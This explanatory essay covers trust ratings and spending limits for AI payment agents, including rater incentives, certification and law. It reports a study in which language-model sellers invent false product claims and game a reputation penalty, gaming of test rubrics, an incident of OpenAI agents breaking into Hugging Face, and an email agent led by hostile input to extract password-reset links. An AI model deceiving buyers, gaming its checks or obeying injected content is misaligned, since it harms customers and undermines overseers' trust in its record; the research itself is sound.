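Payments are better evidence than reviews if a manipulator has to give the money to someone else. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds ratings from payments alone. Its dataset contains 66 million payments made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services automatically. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

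Anduin rates providers separately for each buyer. It starts with the providers the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at which new providers those customers pay. A manipulator can invent customers for a worthless provider, but those customers count only if they have spent money at providers the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that the resulting score cannot exceed the amount the manipulator has paid to outsiders, however many identities it creates.

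The researchers tried three ways to calculate the score. In their example, a buyer has paid a known provider $4. A second customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a newcomer, and a third has paid $1 to each. The strict version limits the newcomer's score to 4, the amount the buyer paid. The second version applies the $4 limit to each of the other two customers separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The third combines those two limits into a shared limit of $8, which the larger customer's payments can fill, so the score is 8.

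To test the ratings, the researchers used 90 days of payments to predict which new provider each buyer would pay next. In the following 30 days, only 813 of the 136,646 buyers paid an established provider for the first time. They also calculated how much a simulated manipulator would have to spend to raise its own provider's rank on all 813 buyers' lists.

| Method | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
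|---|---|---|---|
| Count a provider's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Count customers shared with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin, strict | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Anduin, separate limits | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Anduin, pooled limits | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

With pooled limits, Anduin predicted almost as well as counting shared customers, and first place cost 23 times as much. First place on every list at once cost $8,259, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. A top-ten place cost less than 3% of their spending, and first place with the largest buyer cost $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. The limits do protect buyers, but much less when a manipulator targets one individually.

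Anduin also predicts what buyers will choose, not how a provider behaves. An agent that overpays refunds could have many loyal customers. New buyers get no ratings, and a new provider has none until someone in the buyer's network pays it. The researchers did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that most x402 payments use. They therefore have an interest in payment records becoming the basis for trust.

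The proof also assumes that the manipulator's provider has no honest customers. A provider that gives good service for six months will have many, and nothing in its payment record will distinguish it from a provider that intends to stay honest.

### Good conduct on small jobs, then one large theft

A contractor that runs a refund agent for several shops could pay thousands of small refunds correctly, earn an A, and then send $50,000 to an accomplice. That transfer would count as one failure in 18,000 requests. The refund claim allows one in 10,000, so the agent could keep its grade.

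Whether such a theft pays depends on what the operator gives up. Take an operator whose agent earns $10 a period, and who values income one period away at 95% of the same income today (a discount factor of 0.95). After it collects the current fee, its future income is worth

10 × 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = $190

If the operator steals $1,000 and loses all future business as a result, it still gains $810 overall. The theft is profitable unless the operator would also lose at least $810 in some other way, such as through a deposit that the marketplace keeps after a theft.

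Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, develop a general model of this choice. An agent's reputation has a level (how good its feedback is) and a maturity (how much evidence supports it), and customers entrust more money to an agent when either is higher. In each period, the agent can serve its customers honestly for a fee or steal part of the money and start again with a worse record. In words, the model gives

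temptation = (share stolen − deposit share − fee) × money entrusted − cost of re-entry + cost of holding the deposit + value of starting again − value of staying honest

Theft is the better choice when the total is above zero. (The model also subtracts the current fee that a thief gives up, which would reduce the gain in the simple example to $800.)

A better reputation increases both the income an operator would lose and the amount it could steal. If the $10 is a 1% fee on $1,000 of customers' money, and a higher rating doubles the agent's business, its future income rises to $380 but the possible theft rises to $2,000, so the gain from stealing doubles to $1,620. Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which temptation grows with reputation. With a discount factor of 0.995, however, the agent's future income before its business doubled would be worth $1,990, so stealing the $1,000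 would lose money, and a better reputation would make honesty more attractive. Agents with frequent customers are closer to that case because their next payment comes soon.

Deposits can close the gap, but they are expensive. At a discount factor of 0.95, locking up $810 for one period costs the operator about $40, four times what the agent earns. An honest operator would refuse unless the marketplace paid interest on the deposit or required it only while a large job was open. This example violates the model's assumption that holding the deposit always costs less than the agent earns in fees.

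The deposit also has to be larger if some thefts go unpunished. If the marketplace catches only half of them, it needs a deposit of $1,810 to deter the same $1,000 theft. Somebody must also decide when an operator forfeits its deposit, which gives dishonest customers a reason to make false accusations.

It may be cheaper to limit how much an agent can steal. In the example, $190 of future income is enough to deter any theft up to $190 without a deposit. But the limit has to cover all customers together, because an agent that ten shops each trust with $100 could steal $1,000.

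*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that keeps such a total. The system sets up some trust at the start, and a buyer builds more trust in a provider by paying it and then reporting a good result. A payment goes through only if a chain of unused trust connects the buyer to the provider. The system reserves that trust until the buyer reports on the job. A good or neutral report releases it, and a bad one uses it up permanently. If honest participants extend a total of $20 in trust to a dishonest group, they can lose at most $20, however many identities the group creates. In the paper's own tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit.

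Approving a common payment this way costs $0.04 to $0.21. The median x402 payment in the Anduin data was one cent, so the check would cost at least four times as much as a typical purchase and would make sense only for larger ones. The system also needs a set of participants whom everyone trusts at the start.

A rating issuer can apply the same principle without building a payment system. It can grade an agent separately for jobs up to $500 and for larger ones, so that a good record on small refunds doesn't raise the agent's rating for large ones. It can also report the money lost alongside the number of failures. Honest agents then need a separate record for each size of job, and many will stay unrated for the large ones.

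### A new name after a bad record

The full $190 deters theft only if the operator can't return under a new name. If it could return and immediately earn $10 a period again, it would lose nothing. If it needed ten periods without income to rebuild its business, it would lose about $76, and the deposit would have to be $924 instead of $810.

Gatta and colleagues' study of such whitewashing builds on "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", a 2001 paper by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick. Friedman and Resnick argued that when people can change names freely, a community can still sustain cooperation by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting worse treatment until they have built a record. This disadvantages honest newcomers, whom nobody can tell apart from returning cheats.

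Rating scales that treat new agents generously give operators a reason to register a badly rated agent again. Under Hood's suggested starting score of about 0.5, an agent that has fallen to 0.30 would gain 0.2 by doing so. On a letter scale, an operator with a D would usually prefer NR (not rated). To remove that advantage, buyers would have to treat an unrated agent no better than a badly rated one, which would make it very hard for a new developer to get a first customer.

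Identities on ERC-8004 are easy to obtain. Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base have a valid registration file and list at least one service. Xiong and colleagues describe most of the rest as placeholders. These figures don't measure how common whitewashing is, because an agent that returns under a new identity looks like any other newcomer.

The alternative is to make identities hard to replace. A registry can charge an entry fee, but the fee deters small developers as well as cheats. It can also tie each agent to a verified person or company, as Experian and Socure do, so that an operator's bad record carries over to its next agent. Operators then lose their anonymity, and the registry still has to catch people who register through a friend or a new company.

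Punishing an agent lightly under its old name can deter misconduct less than forcing it to start again. If the agent in the example kept its identity after the theft and its income fell only from $10 to $8 a period, it would lose $38 of future income, half of what it would lose from ten empty periods. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for a given value of future business, misconduct becomes more attractive as an agent keeps more of its reputation afterward. An issuer weakens the deterrent if it lets a serious violation fade quickly from the score or reclassifies it too readily.

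### How language models react to a falling reputation

These calculations assume that someone weighs future income against present gain. A human operator might, but the language model that runs the agent may not. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using a simulated marketplace where language models wrote product listings and competed for buyers. Even when told to be honest, the models invented product features, and 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false.

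The marketplace had access only to complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowered a seller's reputation when complaints exceeded a tolerated level. Sellers with lower reputations made fewer sales. To isolate the effect of this penalty, the researchers compared models that faced it with models that did not, and gave both groups the same neutral prompt to reflect.

The penalty alone barely changed how much the models lied. Lying fell only when a drop in reputation also triggered a note to reconsider whatever might have hurt the model's sales, with no mention of honesty. When the note stayed in the model's memory, the share of false claims fell by 57 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B and 62 in Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that lied most, and by 17 in GPT-4.1-mini and 34 in Gemini-2.5-Flash. Explaining the penalty in the prompt every round worked much less well, and about half the added claims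 remained false.

A rating issuer can't normally add a note to somebody else's agent. In this experiment, the penalty still protected buyers by sending fewer of them to dishonest sellers. A real operator who saw sales fall might also change the agent's instructions. But an agent won't necessarily behave better because it has a reputation to lose. The experiment ran for six rounds of simulated trading and used older models, so newer ones may respond differently.

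In the same experiment, honest sellers kept 89% to 96% of their normal sales when the penalties made no allowance for mistaken complaints, and all of their normal sales when the penalties included that allowance.

### Tuning the agent to the rubric

If a rating allows for mistakes, sellers can lie a little without being penalized. Yang and colleagues told the models to invent as much as they could without triggering the penalty. The models misjudged the limit so badly that between 47% and 77% of their added claims were false, and their reputations collapsed. They misled 24% to 35% of buyers, whereas a seller that calculated the limit exactly would have misled about 2%. An operator who used a spreadsheet to calculate the limit would probably get closer to it.

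An operator can see from published weights which improvements earn the most points. Agent A, from the earlier comparison, fails 2% of its integrity checks. Under Mnemom's weights, its operator could gain 8 points by eliminating those failures, or 35 by raising drift stability and coherence to perfect scores. A buyer would much prefer that the operator eliminate the failures, but earning the 35 points might involve little more than leaving the agent alone and declaring the same values as its neighbours.

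Tuning for a higher score is harmless, even useful, when a component measures the failure itself. If an agent can score better only by no longer paying refunds without approval, an operator who works to raise the score is doing what the shop wants. Operators can manipulate the rating through components they can improve without changing the agent's conduct, such as the length of its documentation. Removing these components from the total is a better defence than hiding their weights.

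An operator can also gain from luck by testing several versions of an agent and submitting the best. An agent that accepts 1% of forged approvals has about a 5% chance of rejecting all 300 forgeries in a test. If the operator tests ten versions that each have this 1% failure rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one rejects every forgery. The operator submits that one, and the issuer sees a record that seems to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

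An issuer that sees only the winning version cannot correct for how many versions the operator tried. It can ask operators to register every version before testing and publish how many they tried, but an operator who has a copy of the test can run it in private. Testing the submitted version again on 300 new forgeries is safer, and reduces the chance of a lucky agent getting through both stages to about 2%.

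The second test also rejects more good agents. An agent that accepts only 1 forgery in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing the first test and a 55% chance of passing both. The issuer can reject fewer good agents by making the second test longer and allowing a few failures, but this costs more. A second test by one rater also cannot stop operators from taking an agent to several raters and showing buyers only the best grade.

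### Open and secret rubrics

If the issuer publishes its rubric, outsiders can recalculate a score and find mistakes, such as the double-counted adapter in HOL's sample record. Operators can see what to fix, and buyers can check whether the rating covers the failures they care about. A secret rubric makes it harder for operators to tune their agents to the score, but outsiders can't tell a well-designed score from an arbitrary one, or notice if the issuer scores a client leniently. Outsiders had little chance of discovering AgentRisk's meaningless hash adjustments until the company disclosed them.

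An issuer can publish the definition of each failure, the rating's components and weights, and the rules for combining them, while keeping secret only the next set of test cases and the choice of which records to audit. An operator then knows that the test will include forged approvals but not which ones, and preparing an agent for every possible forgery is close to making it check approvals properly.

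The issuer can publish a hash of the hidden test cases before testing and release the cases afterwards. Anyone can then check the cases against the hash to confirm that the issuer didn't change them to suit a client.

Hidden tests don't stay secret for long, because the agent receives the test requests and its operator can log them. The issuer therefore needs new cases for each round, which costs money and makes scores harder to compare between rounds. If the new forgeries are more convincing than the old ones, an unchanged agent will score lower. The issuer can check for this by running both sets on the same few agents before it replaces the old set.

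Audits of real work also need to be unpredictable. An operator who knows that the issuer inspects the first week of every quarter can behave well that week and badly for the other twelve. Picking the week at random costs the issuer no more, and an operator who cheats every week will be cheating during the audit. But honest operators then have to keep their records ready all year. A random week has only a 1 in 13 chance of covering a single theft, so for large payments the issuer still needs a deposit or a limit on what the agent can take.

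## Choosing who issues the rating and who pays for it

An operator can inflate its agent's grade by going to several raters and publishing only the best result, even when every rater is honest. Suppose an agent's true score is 940, an A starts at 950, and each rater's measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. A single rater will give the agent an A 31% of the time, but at least one of three raters will do so 67% of the time.

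Raters who depend on operators' fees also have an incentive to be lenient, because a strict rater loses clients to more lenient ones. The strength of this incentive depends on who issues the rating and who pays for it.

| Possible issuer | Who usually pays | Who gains from a high grade | Who bears the loss from a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | The developer | The developer | Customers, and the developer if they leave or sue |
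| The platform that hosts the agent | Sellers, through commission | The seller and the platform | Buyers, and the platform if it refunds them |
| A monitoring vendor | The operator | The operator, and the vendor if it keeps the client | Buyers |
| An insurer | The policyholder, through its premium | The policyholder, which pays less for cover | The insurer up to the policy limit, and the victims beyond it |
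| A non-profit or university | Donors, members or research funders | The developer | Buyers |
| A licensed auditor | The developer or operator | The developer or operator | Buyers, and the auditor if it loses its licence or a lawsuit |

The issuers with the best evidence tend to have the most to gain from a high grade. A platform can compare payments and complaints across all its sellers, but it earns commission on the sales that good grades bring in, and it may sell agents of its own. A monitoring vendor such as Mnemom monitors the agent as it runs, but an operator whose agent gets a low grade, such as CCC, can stop using the vendor's software.

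### Issuer-pays before 2008

The best-documented precedent is the rating of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank pooled thousands of loans and sold claims on the payments in layers, called tranches. The top tranche was paid first, so its investors lost nothing until losses had used up the tranches below. Investors accepted lower interest on a tranche rated AAA, the highest rating, so the bank earned more when more of the pool was AAA. If a rating agency required $20 million of lower tranches in a $100 million pool, the bank could sell $80 million as AAA, but if another agency required only $15 million, it could sell $85 million. Banks could ask several agencies for a preliminary view before deciding which to hire.

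Many of the ratings were badly wrong. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that grade. Fees were one cause, but the agencies also underestimated how many borrowers would default together.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, looked for leniency that the agencies' models could not explain. They studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts, and compared the size of the AAA tranche that a leading agency's own model supported with the size the agency approved. The agency often approved a larger tranche, and its additions were largest for deals where the model supported the smallest AAA tranches. The deals with the largest additions later suffered the worst downgrades. On average, the AAA tranches had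 only enough protection to justify a BBB rating.

That result shows leniency but doesn't show that fees caused it. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) tests the cause more directly. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. In the years between, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise came in bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had more to gain.

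The agencies respond that investors use ratings only because they trust them, so an agency that inflated one client's grade would put the rest of its business at risk. Some evidence supports this. Two Federal Reserve economists, Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, studied how far the bond market had anticipated downgrades between 1997 and 2002 to test whether agencies were holding back bad news about clients. They found little sign of this and concluded in 2003 that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

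Both findings can be right. In ordinary corporate bonds, an agency has thousands of clients and no single client matters much. In mortgage securities, a handful of banks brought most of the deals, and the losses took years to appear. Raters of AI agents are closer to the mortgage case. They are new, so they have little reputation to lose, and a few large developers could supply much of their income. Failures happen quickly, but operators hold the records, so an inflated grade could go unnoticed for a long time.

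The bond agencies still face this pressure. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* relays a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which advise Anthropic and OpenAI on going public, were lobbying the agencies to give both companies investment-grade credit ratings.

### Paying the rater some other way

Buyers could pay for ratings instead. Until the 1970s, bond investors did this by subscribing to the agencies' manuals. A common explanation for the change is that photocopiers let investors share the manuals without paying. The problem is worse for agent ratings, because any program can look up a public grade and pass it on. An issuer could keep its grades private and charge for them, but then an unfamiliar agent could not show its grade to a new customer.

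A marketplace could also take a small levy on every sale and choose the rater itself. The strongest evidence for this arrangement comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment mattered by itself, and a marketplace that copied only the levy might see a much smaller drop in false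 reports.

Non-profit issuers can depend on the companies they examine even if they charge no fees. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few non-profits could replace a gift of that size, and a company can decline to repeat it, though none of this shows that METR treated OpenAI leniently.

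Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests consumer products, are planning an "open neutral rating service" as part of a project called Loyal Agents. The lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes the service, which would rate how well an agent performs and what level of legal duty it achieves, such as care or loyalty to its user. The plan also includes a judge model that applies a handbook and set scenarios to an agent's interactions, simulated environments for testing that judge, and cryptographic protection for the ratings.

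Loyalty to the user is useful to rate because raters paid by operators have little reason to measure it. A shop may benefit from a refund agent that wrongly turns away half its customers. The lab has so far published its aims but no ratings. It does not name a funder for the service, and it plans to bring companies together to agree on industry standards, which would give the companies it rates some influence over the test. Consumer Reports has long bought the products it tests in ordinary shops. A rating service could similarly pose as a customer and send an agent refund requests, although it would not see the payment logs.

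### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) uses a different arrangement, in which the vendor pays and insurance is supposed to keep the certifier honest. Its AIUC-1 standard groups controls into six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society, which covers misuse such as cyberattacks. An improper $900 refund would come under reliability, which includes tests for unauthorised tool calls.

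Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process from the viewpoint of the first firm authorised to audit against the standard. It typically takes four to eight weeks. Together with the commercial arrangements that *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* sets out, the work divides as follows:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard and updating it each quarter | AIUC, with advice from industry |
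| Choosing the agent and the scope of the audit | The vendor |
| Finding gaps in the vendor's controls and helping to close them | AIUC |
| Attacking the agent to see whether the controls hold | AIUC |
| Reviewing the evidence and writing the report | An auditor that AIUC accredits and the vendor chooses |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Designing and selling insurance for the agent | AIUC |
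| Paying claims | An insurance company |

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that the technical tests include more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variants of the same attack. Mindgard, which sells testing software to companies preparing for the audit, also notes that AIUC has published no procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a failure suspends the certificate or only leads to a discussion.

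Buyers should also ask how an auditor checked the safety domain. Mindgard treats attack tests as compulsory in that domain, while Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some safety and society requirements. AIUC revises its AIUC-1 standard so often that both may have been right when they wrote. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results. He also advises them to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, because AIUC-1 leaves the definition of "AI agent" to the vendor.

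### Whether insurance punishes lax certification

Zeltser reports that the security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest in each of AIUC's roles. Zeltser himself compares the arrangement to credit ratings that issuers pay for. Schellman says that it only assesses and never advises, so nothing biases its conclusions. That keeps Schellman from assessing its own work, but the vendor still picks the auditor. Another firm, Sensiba, has provisional accreditation, and vendors will find it easier to shop for a lenient auditor as the number of auditors grows.

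AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, replied to the comparison with Moody's in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in the company. They confirmed that the companies building agents pay a yearly fee of roughly five to six figures. Kvist argued that Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, whereas AIUC would lose money on bad certificates. AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for which an insurer provides the capital. The insurer would pay AIUC according to the policies' profit, so large claims would leave AIUC with little or nothing. If claims stayed high, insurers would stop working with it.

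The founders also cite historical precedents. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance with making Philadelphia's buildings safer, and Kvist cites the safety mark on electrical goods as another standard that grew out of insurers' losses. Sharon Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that AIUC plans to offer better terms for certified agents, much as car insurers do for cars with airbags.

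How well this works depends on the sums involved. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 for certifying a doubtful agent and receives 20% of the insurer's profit on its policy (both figures are invented). If the agent is likely to cause an extra $40,000 in claims, AIUC's share of the profit falls by $8,000, so it still gains $42,000 by granting the certificate. Refusing would be better for AIUC financially only if the extra claims were likely to exceed $250,000. The threat of losing its insurers is probably a stronger restraint. This again relies on reputation, but insurers see every claim and lose their own money, so they are harder to fool than bond investors were.

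Insurance also leaves gaps. An agent can be certified without being insured, in which case AIUC doesn't directly lose money when the agent fails. A customer who wrongly loses a $30 refund is unlikely to make a claim, and so is a person who never learns that the agent leaked their bank details. Insurers also have little claims history, and Dattani described feeding the results of attack tests into their pricing models instead. Until enough real claims come in, an insurer that relies on AIUC's tests cannot independently tell whether they were too easy.

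The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance, instead of letting them choose and pay private verifiers. Insurers would then risk their own money on each assessment. They could require clients to meet safety standards, charge riskier ones more and refuse claims from those who broke the terms. But an insurer profits when it charges for more risk than it takes on, so it may prefer to publish a grade that is too harsh.

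Evidence could settle much of this dispute. AIUC, its insurers and outside researchers would need to publish:

- the share of AIUC's income that falls when claims rise;
- how many agents fail an audit or a quarterly test, and what happens to their certificates;
- claims per certified agent, compared with uncertified agents doing similar work;
- the results when an outsider repeats the tests on a random sample of certified agents, without knowing which ones have insurance.

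The last item would be the most informative. If certified agents did as well in the outsider's tests as in AIUC's, the critics' objection would be much weaker. If only the insured agents did as well, AIUC might be testing more strictly when its own money was at stake. It might also have chosen the safest agents to insure, so researchers would have to compare insured and uninsured agents that looked equally risky beforehand.

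### Laws that bind raters

Most agent trust ratings fall outside the two European laws on raters and the two that California passed in September 2026.

| Law | What it covers | Whether it reaches an agent trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 1060/2009 on credit rating agencies | Opinions on the creditworthiness of a company, a debt or a financial instrument | No, unless the grade expresses whether somebody will repay a debt |
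| EU Regulation 2024/3005 on ESG ratings | Opinions and scores on environmental, social and governance matters, for companies and financial products among others | Not a grade for an agent's conduct, though possibly a score for how well a company governs its AI |
| California's SB 813 | Auditors that apply for designation as "independent verification organizations" | Only if the issuer also conducts audits that the law covers, and applies |
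| California's AB 1405 | Audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law | Only if the issuer sells the rating as an audit of that kind |

An issuer could still adopt the European rules voluntarily, and some of them address problems that agent raters face. A credit rating agency must publish its methods, may not advise the companies it rates on their structure or activities, and must supply its record of past ratings for a public database. It must also disclose which borrowers came to it for a preliminary rating, including those that then hired another agency. If agent raters followed this last rule, a buyer could see when an operator had shopped for a rating, for example by trying three raters and publishing only one grade.

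The ESG regulation, which has applied since July 2026, separates businesses more strictly. The same company may not sell both ESG ratings and consulting, audits or credit ratings. AIUC helps vendors fix their controls and then tests them, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule like that.

CalMatters' copy of California's *AB 1405* (2026) defines a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs "for compliance with state law". A grade for how often the refund agent exceeds $500 would not be a covered audit, because the limit is the shop's own rule. If the issuer certified that the agent had the safeguards required by a California privacy law, it would probably be selling a covered audit.

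From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or sell such an audit without registering with the state. Registered auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or evaluate systems they designed or operated for the client. The second restriction matters most for a monitoring vendor like Mnemom, which could not conduct a covered audit of a shop's controls if its own gateway was one of them. Each report must also list what the auditor did not check and where the evidence had gaps, which would be a good requirement for any trust rating.

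SB 813 is voluntary for both developers and auditors. According to CalMatters' copy of *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for verification organizations. These organizations may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. A developer therefore cannot pay a bonus for a good grade, but it can still choose the verifier most likely to give it a good grade. The Institute for Law & AI wants to remove this weakness.

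### Appeals and corrections

Raters make mistakes, and a wrong D can ruin a small operator. The EU's rules for credit ratings offer a starting point. An agency must tell the borrower its grade and the main reasons at least one full working day before publication, so that the borrower can point out factual errors. A minimum procedure for agent ratings could be:

1. The issuer tells the operator about a downgrade before publishing it, with the reasons and the records of the failures it counted. If buyers are in immediate danger, it publishes at once and marks the grade as under review.
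2. The operator can dispute the facts, for instance by producing an approval that the log missed, but cannot reopen the published method for its own case.
3. Somebody who had no part in the original decision rules on the appeal by a fixed deadline and gives written reasons. The fee for the appeal is the same whoever wins.
4. The issuer corrects the grade, notifies everyone who looked it up while it was wrong, and keeps the old grade on record next to the correction.
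5. Customers and third parties can use the same procedure to report failures that the issuer missed.

Without the fifth step, appeals would make ratings too high. In the earlier example of 10,000 checkpoints, the judge model raised 198 false alarms and missed 20 real violations. If the operator successfully appealed every false alarm, the pass rate would rise from 97.2% to 99.2%. That is above the true rate of 99.0%, because the missed violations would still count as passes.

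An issuer such as Mnemom, which recalculates grades every six hours, can't give a day's notice of every small change in a score, but it could limit the notice to changes of letter grade. AB 1405 lets auditors contest their removal from the state register but sets up no appeal for a company that disputes an auditor's findings.

### Who answers for a wrong grade

An agent rated at 1 failure in 10,000 requests will sometimes fail, so a bad refund doesn't prove that its grade was wrong. The operator is responsible for the lost money. The issuer should be held responsible if it ignored evidence, departed from its published method, or stated a failure rate that its records did not support.

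Making agencies pay damages for bad ratings has been difficult even in the bond market. American agencies long argued that their ratings are opinions, protected like newspaper editorials. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the federal government and several states over its ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. Under the EU regulation, investors and borrowers can claim damages from an agency that broke the rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected the rating and caused their loss.

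A shop that looked up an agent's grade usually has no contract with the issuer, so any claim against the issuer would have to rely on general law about negligent or misleading statements. A good grade may not protect the operator or developer in court. As enacted, SB 813 treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Early versions of the bill would have made certification a defence against liability, and a later one would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

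An issuer that wants buyers to rely on its grades could promise them directly that it will compensate anyone who relied on a grade it assigned without following its published method. It could cap the compensation at a stated amount for each agent and buy insurance to cover the promise.

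## Using a rating and keeping it current

A grade has no effect until a buyer attaches a permission to it. The refund shop might let an A-rated agent issue refunds of up to $500 by itself, and send every refund from a BBB-rated agent to a manager. The shop needs a reason for these limits and a plan for what happens to them when the grade changes.

### Two scales of spending limits

*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) ties payment limits directly to a score from 0 to 100. It is an individual's Internet-Draft, which Sharif renewed in August 2026, and it names his own service, AgentPass, as the body that keeps the scores. In *Why AI Agents Need Credit Scores*, Williamson describes AXIS, a public registry he built. AXIS scores agents from 0 to 1,000 and converts the result to a letter.

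| Sharif's level | Per payment | Per day | AXIS grade | Per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | $0 | $0 | D | None recommended |
| L1 | $10 | $50 | BB | Micro-transactions only |
| L2 | $100 | $500 | BBB | $1,000, with escrow |
| L3 | $1,000 | $5,000 | A | $10,000 |
| L4 | $50,000 | $200,000 | AA | $100,000 |
| No higher level | | | AAA | Unlimited |

The rows match the levels of the two scales only by their order. Neither scale gives a failure rate that would show whether an L3 agent is as safe as one rated A.

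The biggest difference is at the top, where AXIS removes an agent's $100,000 limit when its score rises from 899 to 900, while Sharif rules out unlimited access at any level. In Williamson's sample code, the operator reports its own agent's completed tasks to the registry, and his article doesn't explain how AXIS checks them.

AXIS also limits only the size of each transaction, so an A-rated agent could send $10,000 a hundred times in a day. Sharif adds a limit on the total sent in any 24 hours and another for all of a developer's agents combined.

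AXIS calls for escrow for agents rated BBB, meaning that a third party holds the money until the buyer confirms delivery. This suits purchases but not refunds, which have no delivery to wait for. A shop could get a similar benefit by holding each large refund for a day.

AXIS is inconsistent about escrow. Its guidance for software that uses the scores describes both A and BBB as "safe for standard transactions" and calls for escrow or human approval only at BB and below. A developer who followed it would let a BBB agent trade without the escrow in Williamson's table. Williamson told a reader that AXIS leaves enforcement to the developer's software, so AXIS wouldn't stop the payment.

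### Setting the limit by the possible loss

A grade that is good enough for one job can be far too low for another, depending on how much money is at stake. An agent that fails on 0.1% of tasks costs its user an average of one cent per task when $10 is at stake, and $100 per task when $100,000 is at stake.

A buyer can work backwards from the loss it will accept:

highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable average loss per task ÷ loss if the agent fails

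For a buyer who accepts an average loss of $1 per task, this gives:

| Loss if the agent fails | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tasks needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

The last column uses the rule of three. Few agents will complete 300,000 tasks before somebody changes them, so a buyer will rarely have enough evidence to let an agent handle $100,000 alone, whatever its grade.

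The buyer can also calculate when to pay for a human check. Suppose a manager's review costs $5 and catches 90% of bad payments. For an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, the review is worth its cost when the payment exceeds $5 ÷ (0.001 × 0.9), or about $5,600. For an agent that fails once in 10,000, the threshold is about $56,000. A calibrated rating could support this calculation well, because a buyer could look up the failure rate for each grade and set its own threshold.

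Averages are a poor guide when one failure would ruin the buyer. A large bank can treat an average loss of $100 per task as a running cost, but a small shop with $50,000 in the bank would not survive one bad payment of $100,000. Over 1,000 such tasks, the shop would have a 63% chance of at least one such loss. Other failures, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending out a customer's medical records, can't be made acceptable by pricing them into an average. For those, the buyer should require human approval or remove the agent's access, even if the agent is rated AAA.

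A grade also describes an agent's usual conduct, which can change if the agent has just read something hostile. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) describe an agent with permission to read email. It could summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, depending on its input. They propose dividing a measure of trust by a measure of the action's risk. The trust measure is the product of two scores, one for the information the agent has taken in and one for its plan. If the ratio is high, the agent acts alone. If it is middling, the system asks a human, and if it is low, the system refuses.

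The ratio means little unless trust and risk are in comparable units, and the expected-loss calculation uses dollars for both. But the design is useful because even a refund agent with a good grade would need approval after reading a suspicious message.

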